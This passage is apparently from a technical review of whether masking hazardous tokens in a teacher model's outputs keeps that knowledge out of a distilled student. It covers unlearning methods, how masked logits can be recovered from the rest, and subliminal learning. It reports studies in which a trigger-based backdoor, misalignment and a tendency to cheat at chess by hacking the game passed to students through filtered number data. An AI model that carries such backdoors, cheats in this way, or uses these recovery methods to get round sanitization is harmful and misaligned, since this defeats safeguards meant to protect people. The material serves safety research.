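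The choice also depends on the direction of the divergence. Some pipelines use the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\tilde p)$, which is infinite if the student gives any probability to a token whose target is zero. Exact masking then requires a restricted softmax, and without one the developer has to leave a small nonzero probability on the listed tokens.

Zhou and colleagues' formula also shows that masking gives more weight to the relative odds of the remaining tokens. In ordinary distillation, the term that compares these tokens has a weight of $1-p(L)$, so it has little effect at a position where the teacher gives a hazardous token 99% probability. Masking raises the weight to 1, which is 100 times as large at that position. If the relative odds carry traces of the hazardous training, masking trains the student more strongly on those traces, and the increase is largest where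 the teacher gives hazardous tokens the highest probability. A developer could multiply the loss by $1-p(L)$ to restore the old weight, but the weight would then leak information about the deleted probability to the student.

### Results in image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues built an unlearning method, DELETE, on the zero target. They freeze a copy of the trained classifier as the teacher, mask the class to be forgotten in its output, and train the original to match the masked probabilities, using only images of that class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 97% to zero. Accuracy on the other nine was 95.03%, compared with 95.20% for a model retrained without the class. With 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 masked, the model got 1.2% of the forgotten images right. Its accuracy on the remaining classes was 79.3%, compared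 with 80.35% for the retrained model.

They also tested incomplete masking. When they left a quarter of the original probability on the forgotten class, accuracy on that class was 37.3%. When they left half, it was 76.8%. Partial masking therefore gives much less than proportional protection, at least when the teacher is nearly certain of the class. They also flattened the teacher's distribution over the other classes. Accuracy on those classes dropped to 76.9% at a temperature of 5 and 18.8% at 15. The model's usefulness depends mostly on the ratios that masking preserves, so a developer can't flatten them as a precaution without losing accuracy.

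DELETE's student starts with the teacher's weights, so it can inherit hazardous knowledge through them no matter how the logits are changed. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) come closer to the case of interest in *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning*, because their students start from random weights. They had no real training images, so a generator network produced synthetic ones for the teacher to label. When they screened only the inputs, by discarding images that the teacher assigned to the forgotten class, one type of student still recognized 90.3% of that class in photographs of house numbers and 65.7% in CIFAR-10. Changing the teacher's logits instead brought both figures to zero.

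Their method, PostFilter, redistributes the removed logits. It lowers each forgotten class's logit to the smallest logit in the output, adds up the total reduction $\Delta$, and shares it equally among the $K-|L|$ classes that remain:

$$\hat t_k=\begin{cases}t_k+\dfrac{\Delta}{K-|L|} & k\notin L\\[2mm] \min(t) & k\in L\end{cases}$$

Zhang and colleagues report that PostFilter performs better than plain zeroing and rescaling. They suggest that hard clipping distorts what the teacher conveys about the retained classes, but the algebra doesn't support this explanation. Adding the same constant to every retained logit leaves the ratios between the retained classes' probabilities unchanged, so the student learns the same relative odds from both methods. The targets differ only in the small probability that PostFilter leaves on the forgotten classes.

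The measured advantage also varied. In four comparisons, PostFilter improved accuracy on the retained classes by 0.6 to 4.6 percentage points. After the researchers changed the generator to produce fewer images of the forgotten class, the difference ranged from slightly below zero to 1.5 points. A floor may make training more stable because the student can reach it, whereas a target probability of exactly zero keeps pushing the logit down indefinitely. The distinction would matter little for a language model, because the smallest of 150,000 logits usually corresponds to a probability very close to zero.

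PostFilter's students met the token-removal standard almost perfectly, but some failed relearning parity. Zhang and colleagues divided the number of training steps a student needed to relearn the forgotten class by the number a retrained model needed. For the All-CNN architecture, the ratios were 0.91 on house numbers and 1.28 on CIFAR-10, but for ResNet-18 they were 0.52 and 0.45. The ResNet-18 students had scored zero on the class, yet they relearned it in about half as many steps as the retrained model. Synthetic training images may partly explain this, but better general features probably do not, because the retrained ResNet-18 was more accurate on the other classes.

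### Lowering one logit in a language model

*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an unlearning method, brought a softer form of masking to language models. In a passage that the model should forget, it subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the logit of the token that actually comes next. This divides the token's odds by $e^\gamma$, and the model then trains to match the adjusted distribution. As $\gamma$ grows, the method approaches full masking of that token.

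Dong and colleagues tested it on text memorized by the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. At $\gamma=10$, a score for how much of the text an attacker could extract fell from 0.202 to 0.019. The average over six language-understanding benchmarks barely changed, but MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human writing, fell from 0.718 to 0.450. Raising $\gamma$ to 30 changed little, presumably because subtracting 10 already divides the odds by about 22,000. They also tried adjusting only nouns and named entities, which they expected to carry most of the factual content.

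Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, remove the need to tune $\gamma$. They choose the new logit so that the token's probability becomes exactly $1/|V|$, the value it would have if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. For token $k$ with logits $h_i$, the replacement is

$$\tilde h_k=\log\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\exp(h_i)}{|V|-1}$$

Unilogit also recomputes the target at each step from the current model, not the original, and uses the reverse KL divergence, which is possible because the target is nonzero. On a benchmark where a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model must forget BBC news articles, Unilogit balanced forgetting and retention better than UNDIAL.

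A uniform probability, which is meant to represent complete ignorance, does not match what a model that never saw the hazardous documents would predict. In a passage about laboratory work, such a model would still give "flask" a probability far above the uniform value of 1 in 150,000. For a rare reagent, the uniform value might be too high.

Neither method transfers directly to distillation on screened text. Both identify the dangerous token from the next token in the passage, but in a screened corpus the dangerous word appears only in the teacher's predictions. They also act on one token at a time, so suppressing the first reagent in the example would raise the second reagent's probability from 0.05 to 0.056.

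### Changing probabilities without deleting tokens

Fairness researchers, by contrast, wanted a student that still used the sensitive words. Delobelle and Berendt's 2022 rule averages the teacher's probabilities for a pair of words, so 0.6 for "he" and 0.2 for "she" both become 0.4. The pair's total stays the same, so no rescaling is necessary. The method handles only rules of this kind. The researchers also tried a logic-programming system that could express more complex rules, but it often took more than half a second per training example.

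Averaging the probabilities of the two reagents would change them from 0.10 and 0.05 to 0.075 each. The student would no longer learn which reagent the teacher gave the higher probability, but it would still learn that a hazardous reagent belongs there. Averaging might therefore help only if the options are already known and the dangerous secret is which one to choose.

Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, changed the teacher's context instead. For a sentence beginning "She works as a", they also ran the teacher on "He works as a" and combined the two predictions. They tried taking the larger of the two log-probabilities for each token, averaging the log-probabilities, averaging the probabilities, and replacing the original prediction entirely with the one from the gender-swapped sentence. The teacher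 was GPT-2 small, and the student had half as many layers.

The outcome measure was an equitability ratio, which compares the number of generated texts with male associations to the number with female associations. For each group of professions, the smaller count is divided by the larger, so 1 means equal treatment. Ordinary distillation gave an average of 0.492. Changing the teacher's probabilities alone raised it to between 0.499 and 0.587, with the swap scoring highest. Adding gender-swapped sentences to the training text alone gave 0.748, and the best combination of the two methods gave 0.901. The unmodified teacher scored 0.561, so the best change to the probabilities alone left the student only slightly fairer than its teacher.

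The main reason is probably that the student also trained on the original text through the next-token loss, which the changed probabilities did not affect. Gupta and colleagues also left out the usual loss on hidden states, because they saw no easy way to correct a biased representation. A version of their method for hazardous knowledge might replace a pathogen's name with that of baker's yeast and use the teacher's prediction for the harmless sentence. But most hazardous procedures have no obvious harmless counterpart, whereas gendered words can be swapped using an existing dictionary of opposites.

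A more flexible approach transforms all the logits together. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a linear map that deletes a class from a classifier. Their preferred version keeps the pattern of scores that the other classes typically receive on images of the deleted class, but shifts its average, so that the model misclassifies these images in a natural way. This version resembled retrained models much more closely than one with random scores did.

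In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) learn a $|V|\times|V|$ matrix $M$ that transforms a language model's logit vector $Z$, to stop competitors from copying a proprietary teacher. They try to reduce $I(X;Z\mid Y)$, the information that the logits give about the input text $X$ beyond the correct next token $Y$. Since they can't compute this quantity for a language model, they train $M$ on a substitute objective. One term keeps the transformed logits accurate about the next token, and the other makes the gradients that a stand-in student would receive point as far as possible from the original ones. The defense substantially weakened distillation while preserving the teacher's accuracy.

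They also prove that $I(X;MZ\mid Y)\le I(X;Z\mid Y)$ for any matrix $M$. This guarantees little, because an invertible matrix satisfies the inequality without removing any information, so the reduction has to come from training. The training objective would also need to change for sanitization, because it obstructs learning in general rather than learning about a hazardous subject. A developer might instead train the matrix so that a stand-in student fails questions about the hazard but learns everything else.

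Unlike a list, a matrix can lower the logit of "heat" when the logits of certain reagents are high, so it has some sensitivity to context. But a full matrix for Qwen3's vocabulary would have about 23 billion entries.

### Where token lists fail

**Subword pieces.** A list of masked tokens can remove a word directly only if the word is a single token. A tokenizer might split "neurotoxin" into "neuro" and "toxin", and "neuro" also begins "neurology". Masking "neuro" damages harmless text, but if it stays in the distribution, the student can still learn from the teacher that such a word is likely to come next. Even common words can need several entries, because, as Delobelle and Berendt point out, some tokenizers give a word different tokens depending on whether a space or punctuation mark precedes it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* removed 43 tokens to cover the single-token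 spellings of ten animals.

**Synonyms.** *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that masking an exact token removes it from the loss but leaves in tokens with similar meanings. Rescaling then makes those tokens more likely, most strongly where the teacher is most confident in the masked token. If the teacher gives 99% to the listed name of a toxin and 0.3% to an unlisted abbreviation, masking the name and rescaling raises the abbreviation to 30%.

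It's also hard to know which words to mask. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that a teacher trained to love one animal ranked related tokens in its top 10 more than a hundred times as often as before. But most of the changes in the top 10 involved tokens unrelated to animals. If a simple preference affects the vocabulary this widely, training on years of virology literature presumably affects much more of it.

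An English blocklist leaves the French and Chinese names of a pathogen in place, and rescaling raises their probabilities too. Even small leftovers may be enough for the student to learn from. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned basic French from short French passages in otherwise English documents. Translating the list helps catch these names, but it also removes many more ordinary words by accident.

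Masking individual tokens misses dangerous sequences of ordinary words. Much of a laboratory protocol consists of words like "heat", "filter" and "overnight", which no sensible mask list would include, so masking has no effect on them even if the order of the steps is the secret. *Learning with Unlearning* has the same problem when asked to delete part of a class. The examples to be deleted share a label with examples that should stay, so the request adds nothing to the mask.

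**Numbers.** A temperature or concentration may be the most valuable part of a protocol, but its digits also appear in prices and dates. Dubiński and colleagues removed digits, number words such as "seven" and sign words such as "minus". On part of their data, they instead allowed only tokens made of letters, commas and spaces. They could do this because their student had no other use for numbers, but a general-purpose student trained this way would be bad at arithmetic. Removing only the correct digit isn't enough, because the probabilities of nearby digits may help the student infer it.

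### Masks that depend on the context

The natural response to these failures is to let the list vary with the text, so that "heat" stays in a recipe but is masked in a dangerous protocol. Rathi and Radford show that a classifier can make such distinctions for the tokens in a corpus. To train models capable in biology but not medicine, they filtered individual tokens from the pre-training text. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, removing the flagged tokens reduced medical ability as much as cutting compute by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for filtering whole documents.

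Distillation makes the classifier's task harder. Rathi and Radford's classifier labels each token in the text once, whereas a masking filter has to classify the teacher's candidate tokens at each position, whether or not they appear in the text. With 32 candidates per position, a corpus of 1 trillion tokens would require 32 trillion classifications. Many candidates would also be ambiguous, because whether a word like "heat" is dangerous may depend on the next ten words.

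A mask that varies with context can also reveal the passages it is supposed to protect. A fixed list removes the same tokens everywhere, so their absence doesn't single out any passage. But if the filter removes "phosphorus" only from dangerous contexts, by setting its target probability to zero there, the student learns to predict the word in gardening advice and suppress it in dangerous contexts. To do this, the student has to tell the two kinds of context apart, so it learns part of the classifier's judgment about what is dangerous. Someone with access to the student's probabilities could then look for protected passages by searching for places where an obvious word is strangely unlikely.

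A restricted softmax reduces this problem because it doesn't train the student to suppress the word. Dropping the whole position from the loss avoids the problem more thoroughly, but the student also misses anything benign it could have learned there. Rathi and Radford's version of this, called loss masking, still lets the model read the flagged tokens as context for later predictions. They warn that the model may form useful representations of those tokens anyway, so they also tried replacing them with a placeholder.

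If the filter looks only at the text, the pattern of gaps reveals nothing about the teacher. In the coin-toss test from the previous section, the text and the filter are the same for both teachers, so the gaps fall in the same places whichever teacher the coin selects. The student may learn what the classifier flags as dangerous, but it doesn't learn this from the teacher.

A filter that also depends on the teacher's probabilities can reveal what the teacher knew. Suppose a rule deletes a reagent whenever the teacher gives it more than 1%. If the counterfactual teacher gives it 0.5% and the ordinary teacher gives it 20%, the rule zeroes only the ordinary teacher's probability, so a zero identifies the teacher that knew the answer. Masking after truncation has a similar flaw, even with a fixed list. If a stored position has 27 tokens instead of 32, anyone who reads the file can tell that five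 listed tokens were among the teacher's 32 most probable.

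## How masked probabilities can be inferred from the rest

Applying a fixed list before truncation avoids both of these flaws, but the mask may still remove no information. A language model computes about 150,000 logits from a few thousand numbers, so anyone who knows enough of the logits can calculate the others.

### Solving for the hidden state

At each position, the final layer of a language model produces a hidden state $h$ with $d$ entries. The model then multiplies $h$ by an output matrix $W$, which has one row $w_v$ for each token:

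$$z=Wh,\qquad z_v=w_v\cdot h$$

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, show that a model's logits always lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace, where $d$ is the hidden size, so about $d$ known values are enough to fill in the rest. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, had worried that this same constraint limits the distributions a model can express when $d$ is small.

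Masking and rescaling does not prevent this. Before masking, $\log p(v)=w_v\cdot h-c$, where $c$ is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. For the retained tokens, masking only replaces $c$ with another unknown constant. Subtracting the log-probability of one retained token $r$ cancels the constant:

$$\log\frac{\tilde p(v)}{\tilde p(r)}=(w_v-w_r)\cdot h$$

Every other retained token gives one such linear equation in the $d$ unknown entries of $h$. Stack the differences $w_v-w_r$ as the rows of a matrix $A$ and the log-ratios as a vector $y$, so that $y=Ah$. If $A$ has full column rank, meaning that $d$ of its rows are linearly independent, the equations have exactly one solution, and every masked logit follows from it:

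$$h=(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}y,\qquad z_m-z_r=(w_m-w_r)\cdot h$$

A vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state with two entries, $h=(1,2)$, are enough for an example. The developer masks token M.

| Token | Row of $W$ | Logit | Teacher's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.089 | 0.259 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.242 | 0.705 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| M | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.657 | 0 |

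Someone who knows the rows of $W$ and the last column can recover M's original probability by using C as the reference token. The log-ratio of A to C is 2, and the difference between their rows is (2, 0), so $2h_1=2$. The log-ratio of B to C is 3, and the difference between their rows is (1, 1), so $h_1+h_2=3$. This gives $h=(1,2)$. The difference between the rows of M and C is (2, 1), so $z_M-z_C=4$. M was $e^4\approx 55$ times as likely as C, so its original probability was 0.657.

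In the earlier coin toss between two teachers, suppose the hazardous training was a fine-tune that left $W$ frozen, so both teachers have the same output matrix. The original distribution is then a function of the masked one, so masking leaves the leakage $I(Z;\tilde S)$ unchanged. The masked signal fully meets the token-removal standard but is no closer to being independent of $Z$.

Image classifiers, unlike language models, usually have more features than classes. The ResNet-18 models in *Learning with Unlearning*, for example, compute 512 features and choose among 10 or 100 classes on the CIFAR datasets. The retained logits generally can't determine that many features, so we can't learn much about this problem in language models from good masking results in image classifiers.

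### What the calculation requires

**The output matrix.** Anyone can read the output matrix $W$ from an open-weight model. Knowing $W$ up to multiplication by an invertible $d\times d$ matrix $G$ is also enough, because $G$ cancels in $(WG)(G^{-1}h)=Wh$. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the output matrices of two OpenAI models in this form for under \$20. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Finlayson and colleagues don't need the matrix. They collect $d$ linearly independent outputs, write a partly known output as a combination of them, and use that combination to compute the missing values.

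Both methods use unmasked outputs. If the developer masks a token everywhere, its row never affects the published numbers, so nobody can learn the row from them. A mask that depends on context doesn't provide this protection. If "phosphorus" keeps its probability in gardening advice, someone could estimate its row from those outputs and use it to calculate the masked probability in a dangerous context.

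The equations also assume that the logits are linear in $h$. Yang and colleagues proposed averaging several softmax distributions, which breaks this assumption. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding a nonlinear step inside the output layer as a defense, though it would be inefficient.

Masked probabilities can be inferred if enough other tokens keep theirs. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) needed only $d+1$ log-probabilities per position in theory, where $d$ is the model's hidden size. In practice they used about a hundred more, chosen at random, because some rows of the output matrix $W$ are nearly linear combinations of others. They estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo would require around 4,600 of its 100,277 tokens. A developer who passes on the full distribution of such a model would therefore have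 to mask about 95% of the vocabulary before there were too few equations to solve for the masked values.

Storing only a few tokens per position leaves too few equations to solve for $h$. If 32 values survive, they give 31 equations. If the hidden state has 2,560 entries, as in the teacher that Guigon and colleagues used, $h$ can still vary in at least 2,529 independent directions without changing any stored value. In the small example, if only A and C survive, then $h_1=1$ but $h_2$ could be anything, and so could the logit of M. Top-$k$ storage also reveals that every unmasked token left out had a lower logit than those kept, which narrows the possible values of $h$ but doesn't determine it. Random sampling adds noise. In the version that Anshumann and colleagues settled on, each stored value is the share of random draws that landed on the token, so even the ratios between the stored tokens'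 probabilities are only estimates.

But one masked logit can be calculated without knowing all of $h$ if $w_m-w_r$ is a linear combination of the retained differences. For example, if the row for a toxin's name is almost the same as the row for its capitalized form, the two logits will usually be close, and a single stored value may be enough to estimate the masked one.

Combining positions might also help, even though each position has its own hidden state and so seems to add more unknowns than equations. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* that a model's outputs in different contexts are closely related. They built tables with one row per prompt and one column for each pair of continuation and next token. Low-rank matrices approximated these tables well, even with only the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation.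 They could also write a target prompt's row as a combination of the rows for unrelated or nonsensical prompts, then generate a coherent continuation of the target by querying the model only on those other prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) uses this property as the starting point for a theory of learning such models from their outputs.

The low-rank structure across contexts is only approximate. When Carlini and colleagues collected single-token logits from a model with 2,048-dimensional hidden states, the singular values (which measure how much the outputs vary in each direction) dropped sharply at almost exactly that number. In the tables that Golowich and colleagues built, the singular values declined gradually, following a power law. A low-rank approximation keeps the strongest patterns and loses the weak ones, which may well include a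 rare hazardous fact.

**Sufficient precision.** Rounding or noise in the retained log-ratios carries over to the masked logit. If the errors form a vector $\varepsilon$, the error in $z_m-z_r$ is at most

$$\frac{\lVert w_m-w_r\rVert\,\lVert\varepsilon\rVert}{\sigma_{\min}(A)}$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest singular value of $A$. This value is close to zero when the retained rows barely cover some direction. Suppose B's row were (−1, 0.01), almost the same as C's. The log-ratio of B to C would then be $0.01h_2=0.02$. An error of 0.01 in this ratio would change the estimate of $h_2$ by 1 and the odds of M against C by a factor of 2.7. For comparison, storing a probability in the 16-bit format bfloat16 can change it by up to about 0.4%, an error of 0.004 in its logarithm.

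Carlini and colleagues mention noise as a possible defense but warn that it can make a model less useful. Independent noise on each logit is also a fairly weak defense when the developer keeps the full distribution, because solving 100,000 equations for a few thousand unknowns largely averages out the noise. Noise added to $h$ would not average out, because it shifts all the logits at that position together.

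### What the student learns

A masked value that someone could calculate may never show up in the student's predictions, because the student doesn't solve equations. One exception is a student that has the same output matrix $W$ as the teacher and matches every retained probability under a restricted softmax, which leaves the listed tokens out of the loss. If the retained rows of $W$ have full rank, only one hidden state fits, so the student's $h$ equals the teacher's. The student multiplies $h$ by all of $W$, including the rows for the masked tokens, and so reproduces their logits. The shared matrix therefore determines the rate of the listed tokens, which a restricted softmax alone leaves undetermined.

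A zero target makes an exact match impossible, because a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. With a fixed output matrix, the student may not even get close. In the small example, matching the teacher's ratios between A, B and C forces M to be 55 times as likely as C. The student that minimizes the loss gives 0.11 to A, 0.40 to B, 0.19 to C and 0.30 to M. The masked token, M, keeps almost half of its original probability, and C is now more likely than A, although the teacher made A seven times as likely as C. The example exaggerates the conflict because it has only two dimensions, and a real model has far more freedom to lower one logit without disturbing others.

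If the output matrix is also trained, the student has an easier solution. Moving M's row to (−5, −5) would lower M's logit from 3 to −15 and leave the other three logits exactly right. But the student's hidden state would still be (1, 2), so restoring the old row would bring back the masked probability.

Most students can't match the teacher exactly. A student with narrower hidden states can't share the teacher's output matrix, and the bottleneck that Yang and colleagues describe generally prevents it from reproducing all the teacher's distributions. Training also stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much of the masked signal reaches the student.

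In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Tamas Madl tested a case close to the theorem. He fine-tuned a teacher to favor one token, such as "seven", then trained a copy of the original model to match the teacher on sequences of random tokens, excluding the favored token from both models' outputs when computing the loss. On ordinary prompts, the student's probability for the token rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5 in Pythia-410M and 0.6 in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Freezing Pythia's output matrix barely changed the result (0.54), so the student must have learned to produce hidden states that raise the masked logit. The effect was weaker but still present when the training text was natural language with the token deleted.

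Madl then masked more tokens, starting with those whose rows point in the most similar direction to the favored token's. For "seven", these include "eight" and "nine". Masking 5, 20 and 100 of these neighbors reduced the probability from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03 respectively, while masking the same numbers of random tokens of similar frequency had no effect. These figures come from a single run. With 100 neighbors masked, about 50,000 tokens remain to determine 1,024 entries of $h$, so the masked probabilities should still be recoverable, at least with enough precision, but the student learned very little. Presumably the neighbors had supplied most of the gradient in the relevant direction, and the remaining differences were too small to train on.

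This suggests that a longer list can help even when it removes no information in principle. The developer would have to choose the extra tokens by their rows in $W$, not just by their meaning, and would lose some harmless vocabulary. Storing the student's weights in bfloat16 during training also reduced transfer in Madl's experiments, from 0.51 to 0.04 in Pythia and from 0.79 to 0.16 in Qwen. The common practice of computing in 16 bits while keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights gave no protection.

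The student doesn't need the teacher's exact output matrix. Madl also distilled the Pythia teacher into RedPajama-3B, a separately trained model that uses the same tokenizer, and the average probability of the masked token reached 0.58. The two models' output matrices differ, but tokens have similar neighbors in both. A student that starts from random weights might be safer, because under a restricted softmax it has to learn the masked token's row from the screened text. But if the token is common in harmless writing, its row may well end up with similar neighbors.

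Another of Madl's interventions changed the masked token's row before distillation to remove its overlap with its neighbors' rows. The transfer almost disappeared, though the model could still learn the token from direct training. A developer with a mask list already knows which rows to edit. But the edit changes only how the model turns its hidden states into token probabilities, so a student could still acquire the teacher's hidden states and whatever knowledge they contain.

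It is unclear how far these results extend to hazardous knowledge. A preference for one token requires a similar shift in $h$ almost everywhere, while a laboratory protocol requires different predictions in many specific contexts. Leakage through the output matrix also matters less in some setups. Madl cites work by Schrodi and colleagues in which a student trained on number sequences learned its teacher's preference without relying on similar rows in that matrix. When Madl tried number sequences with a favorite digit masked, the digit's probability reached only 0.017, though this was about 110 times its starting value.

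A student also does not need enough values at any one position to solve for $h$. Dubiński and colleagues kept at most 32 tokens per position before masking, far too few to solve for $h$, but their student still learned part of the hidden function. The student and teacher had identical output matrices because only the attention weights of their shared base model were trained. The student's weights also had to fit millions of positions at once, and weak constraints from many positions can add up even when no single position determines its hidden state.

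## Experiments in which filtered signals still carried a trait or skill

The function that Dubiński and colleagues hid in their teacher turns four whole numbers into four others. A small neural network with random weights defines it, so it could not have appeared in any language model's pre-training data. The teacher, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, needed 50,000 worked examples to learn it well. The student trained on filtered text consisting of 250,000 of the teacher's continuations of word lists and 10,000 of its answers to everyday instructions.

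The predictions of the student trained on masked probabilities explained 38% of the variance in the function's outputs ($R^2 = 0.38$), while those of a student trained on sampled tokens explained none. A linear formula fitted to the 50,000 task examples reached an $R^2$ of 0.27. The first student did better without seeing any of those examples, which is hard to explain unless the masked probabilities carried part of the function. The sampled tokens also carried some information about the task, since both students always answered in the correct format of four numbers separated by commas, while the original model did so on only 3 of 3,000 inputs.

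This was the best of three results. For the other two random functions, the students reached 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below linear fits of 0.27 and 0.26. These scores are still high for models that had no examples to learn from, but the evidence that a student can learn the nonlinear part of a function comes mainly from the best result.

A skill seems to pass more easily when the student already has a weak form of it. The same researchers trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, then had it answer unrelated instructions. They removed all text about letters or spelling and gave the student only the sampled answers, with no probabilities. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A similar run produced about half as much transfer, with the student reaching 44.1% and a control student trained on the original model's answers staying at 26.6%. A student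 that has read ordinary biology textbooks is arguably in a similar position with hazardous biology, since it would be extending what it knows rather than learning an arbitrary function from scratch.

### A backdoor carried by 29 tokens

Dubiński and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt mentioned a woman's name, and in English otherwise. The student then learned from 90,000 number sequences. Its loss compared the two models on only the 29 tokens that occur in such sequences, which excluded every French word, English word and name. The student still answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and on 0.0% of prompts with a male name or no name. For female names absent from the teacher's training, the rate was 20.2%.

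A list of 29 permitted tokens is far stricter than any list of forbidden tokens that a general-purpose pipeline could use. This experiment used the restricted softmax for its loss, while the numerical function had transferred even with a target of zero for masked tokens, so neither way of handling masked tokens prevented transfer.

A third experiment used the same 29 tokens to pass on a tendency to cheat. The teacher played chess against a program that it could beat only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of harmless teachers. The original model presumably already knew how to edit a file, so the training changed its inclination to cheat more than its ability.

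All of these students started from the same base model as their teachers, and several choices made transfer easier. In the function and backdoor experiments, the researchers trained only low-rank adapters (small matrices added to frozen weights) in the attention layers, which they acknowledge is not standard practice. When they put adapters of the same rank on all layers, the rate of French answers never exceeded 1.0%. The chess students did have adapters on all layers, so transfer doesn't always require this restriction. For the backdoor, the researchers also kept only the half of the number sequences most characteristic of the teacher. A developer who wanted a clean student would have no reason to do this and might well do the opposite. Even with this selection, results from the three backdoor runs ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, and nobody yet knows why transfer is strong in some settings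 and weak in others.

### Why imitation on unrelated text moves the student

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first described the effect. The researchers prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it write number sequences. A copy of the same model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither reading the data nor asking a language model to classify it reliably revealed the trait.

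They also proved a theorem that explains why removing related content may not help. It applies when teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Suppose a little fine-tuning has moved the teacher to $\theta_0+\delta$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on some input with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the loss is half the squared difference, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

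$$\Delta\theta=\eta J^{\top}J\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the teacher got its trait from one small gradient step on a loss $\mathcal L$, then $\delta=-\varepsilon\nabla\mathcal L$, and the student's $\mathcal L$ changes by about $\nabla\mathcal L\cdot\Delta\theta=-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\lVert J\delta\rVert^2$. So imitating the teacher, even on unrelated text, lowers $\mathcal L$ or leaves it unchanged.

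The argument also covers masking. Leaving tokens out of the loss deletes rows of $J$, but $\lVert J\delta\rVert^2$ still can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's fine-tuning left all the retained outputs unchanged to first order. A zero target also pushes the student away from the listed tokens, an effect the argument doesn't cover.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker for a realistic teacher. In these experiments $\delta$ contains little besides the trait, because the researchers changed nothing else about the teacher. A commercial teacher would differ from the student's base model in many ways, and its hazardous knowledge might account for a tiny part of $\delta$. The student would still move towards the teacher overall, but could learn very little about the hazard.

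Cloud and colleagues showed that a student network could learn to classify digits without training on digit images or the teacher's digit scores. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits using only the first ten. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The students classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%.

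In Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing 3s, the teacher's output still included a probability for "3". Here the researchers in effect masked every class, yet the student recovered more than half of the skill.

The theorem covers only one small step, so Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the imitation loss with the gradient that would improve digit recognition at every step of a training run. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive on 78% of steps. When they subtracted the shared component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the imitation loss fell just as fast as before. Nearly all of the skill had therefore come from a small, persistent bias in the updates, which a developer could not have detected from the imitation loss alone.

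### Divergence tokens and steering vectors

Two papers from 2026 describe how this happens in language models. Schrodi and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces the effect to *divergence tokens*, the rare places where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the loss removed most of the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* measured how concentrated the signal is by calculating how much more likely each token in a sequence became when the model was prompted to have the trait. The five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67% of the total for a preference for owls and 71% for malicious answers.

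Schrodi and colleagues also found that just rephrasing the prompts usually suppressed the effect. This fragility helps developers, but it also makes a negative test result less convincing. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, trained students on a teacher's step-by-step reasoning and at first saw little sign that the students had picked up the teacher's favorite animal. The preference became much more visible when the test questions also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

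Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector (a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behavior) because it shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Adding this shift to the untrained model made it prefer cats, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the preference.

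This would explain how numbers can carry a preference for cats. The vector has an obvious effect on what the model writes about animals and incidental effects on everything else, including which numbers it picks. A filter removes the text about animals but leaves the incidental effects. The student can reproduce those effects by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference. In a different model, the direction for cats has different incidental effects, so training on the numbers doesn't transfer the preference.

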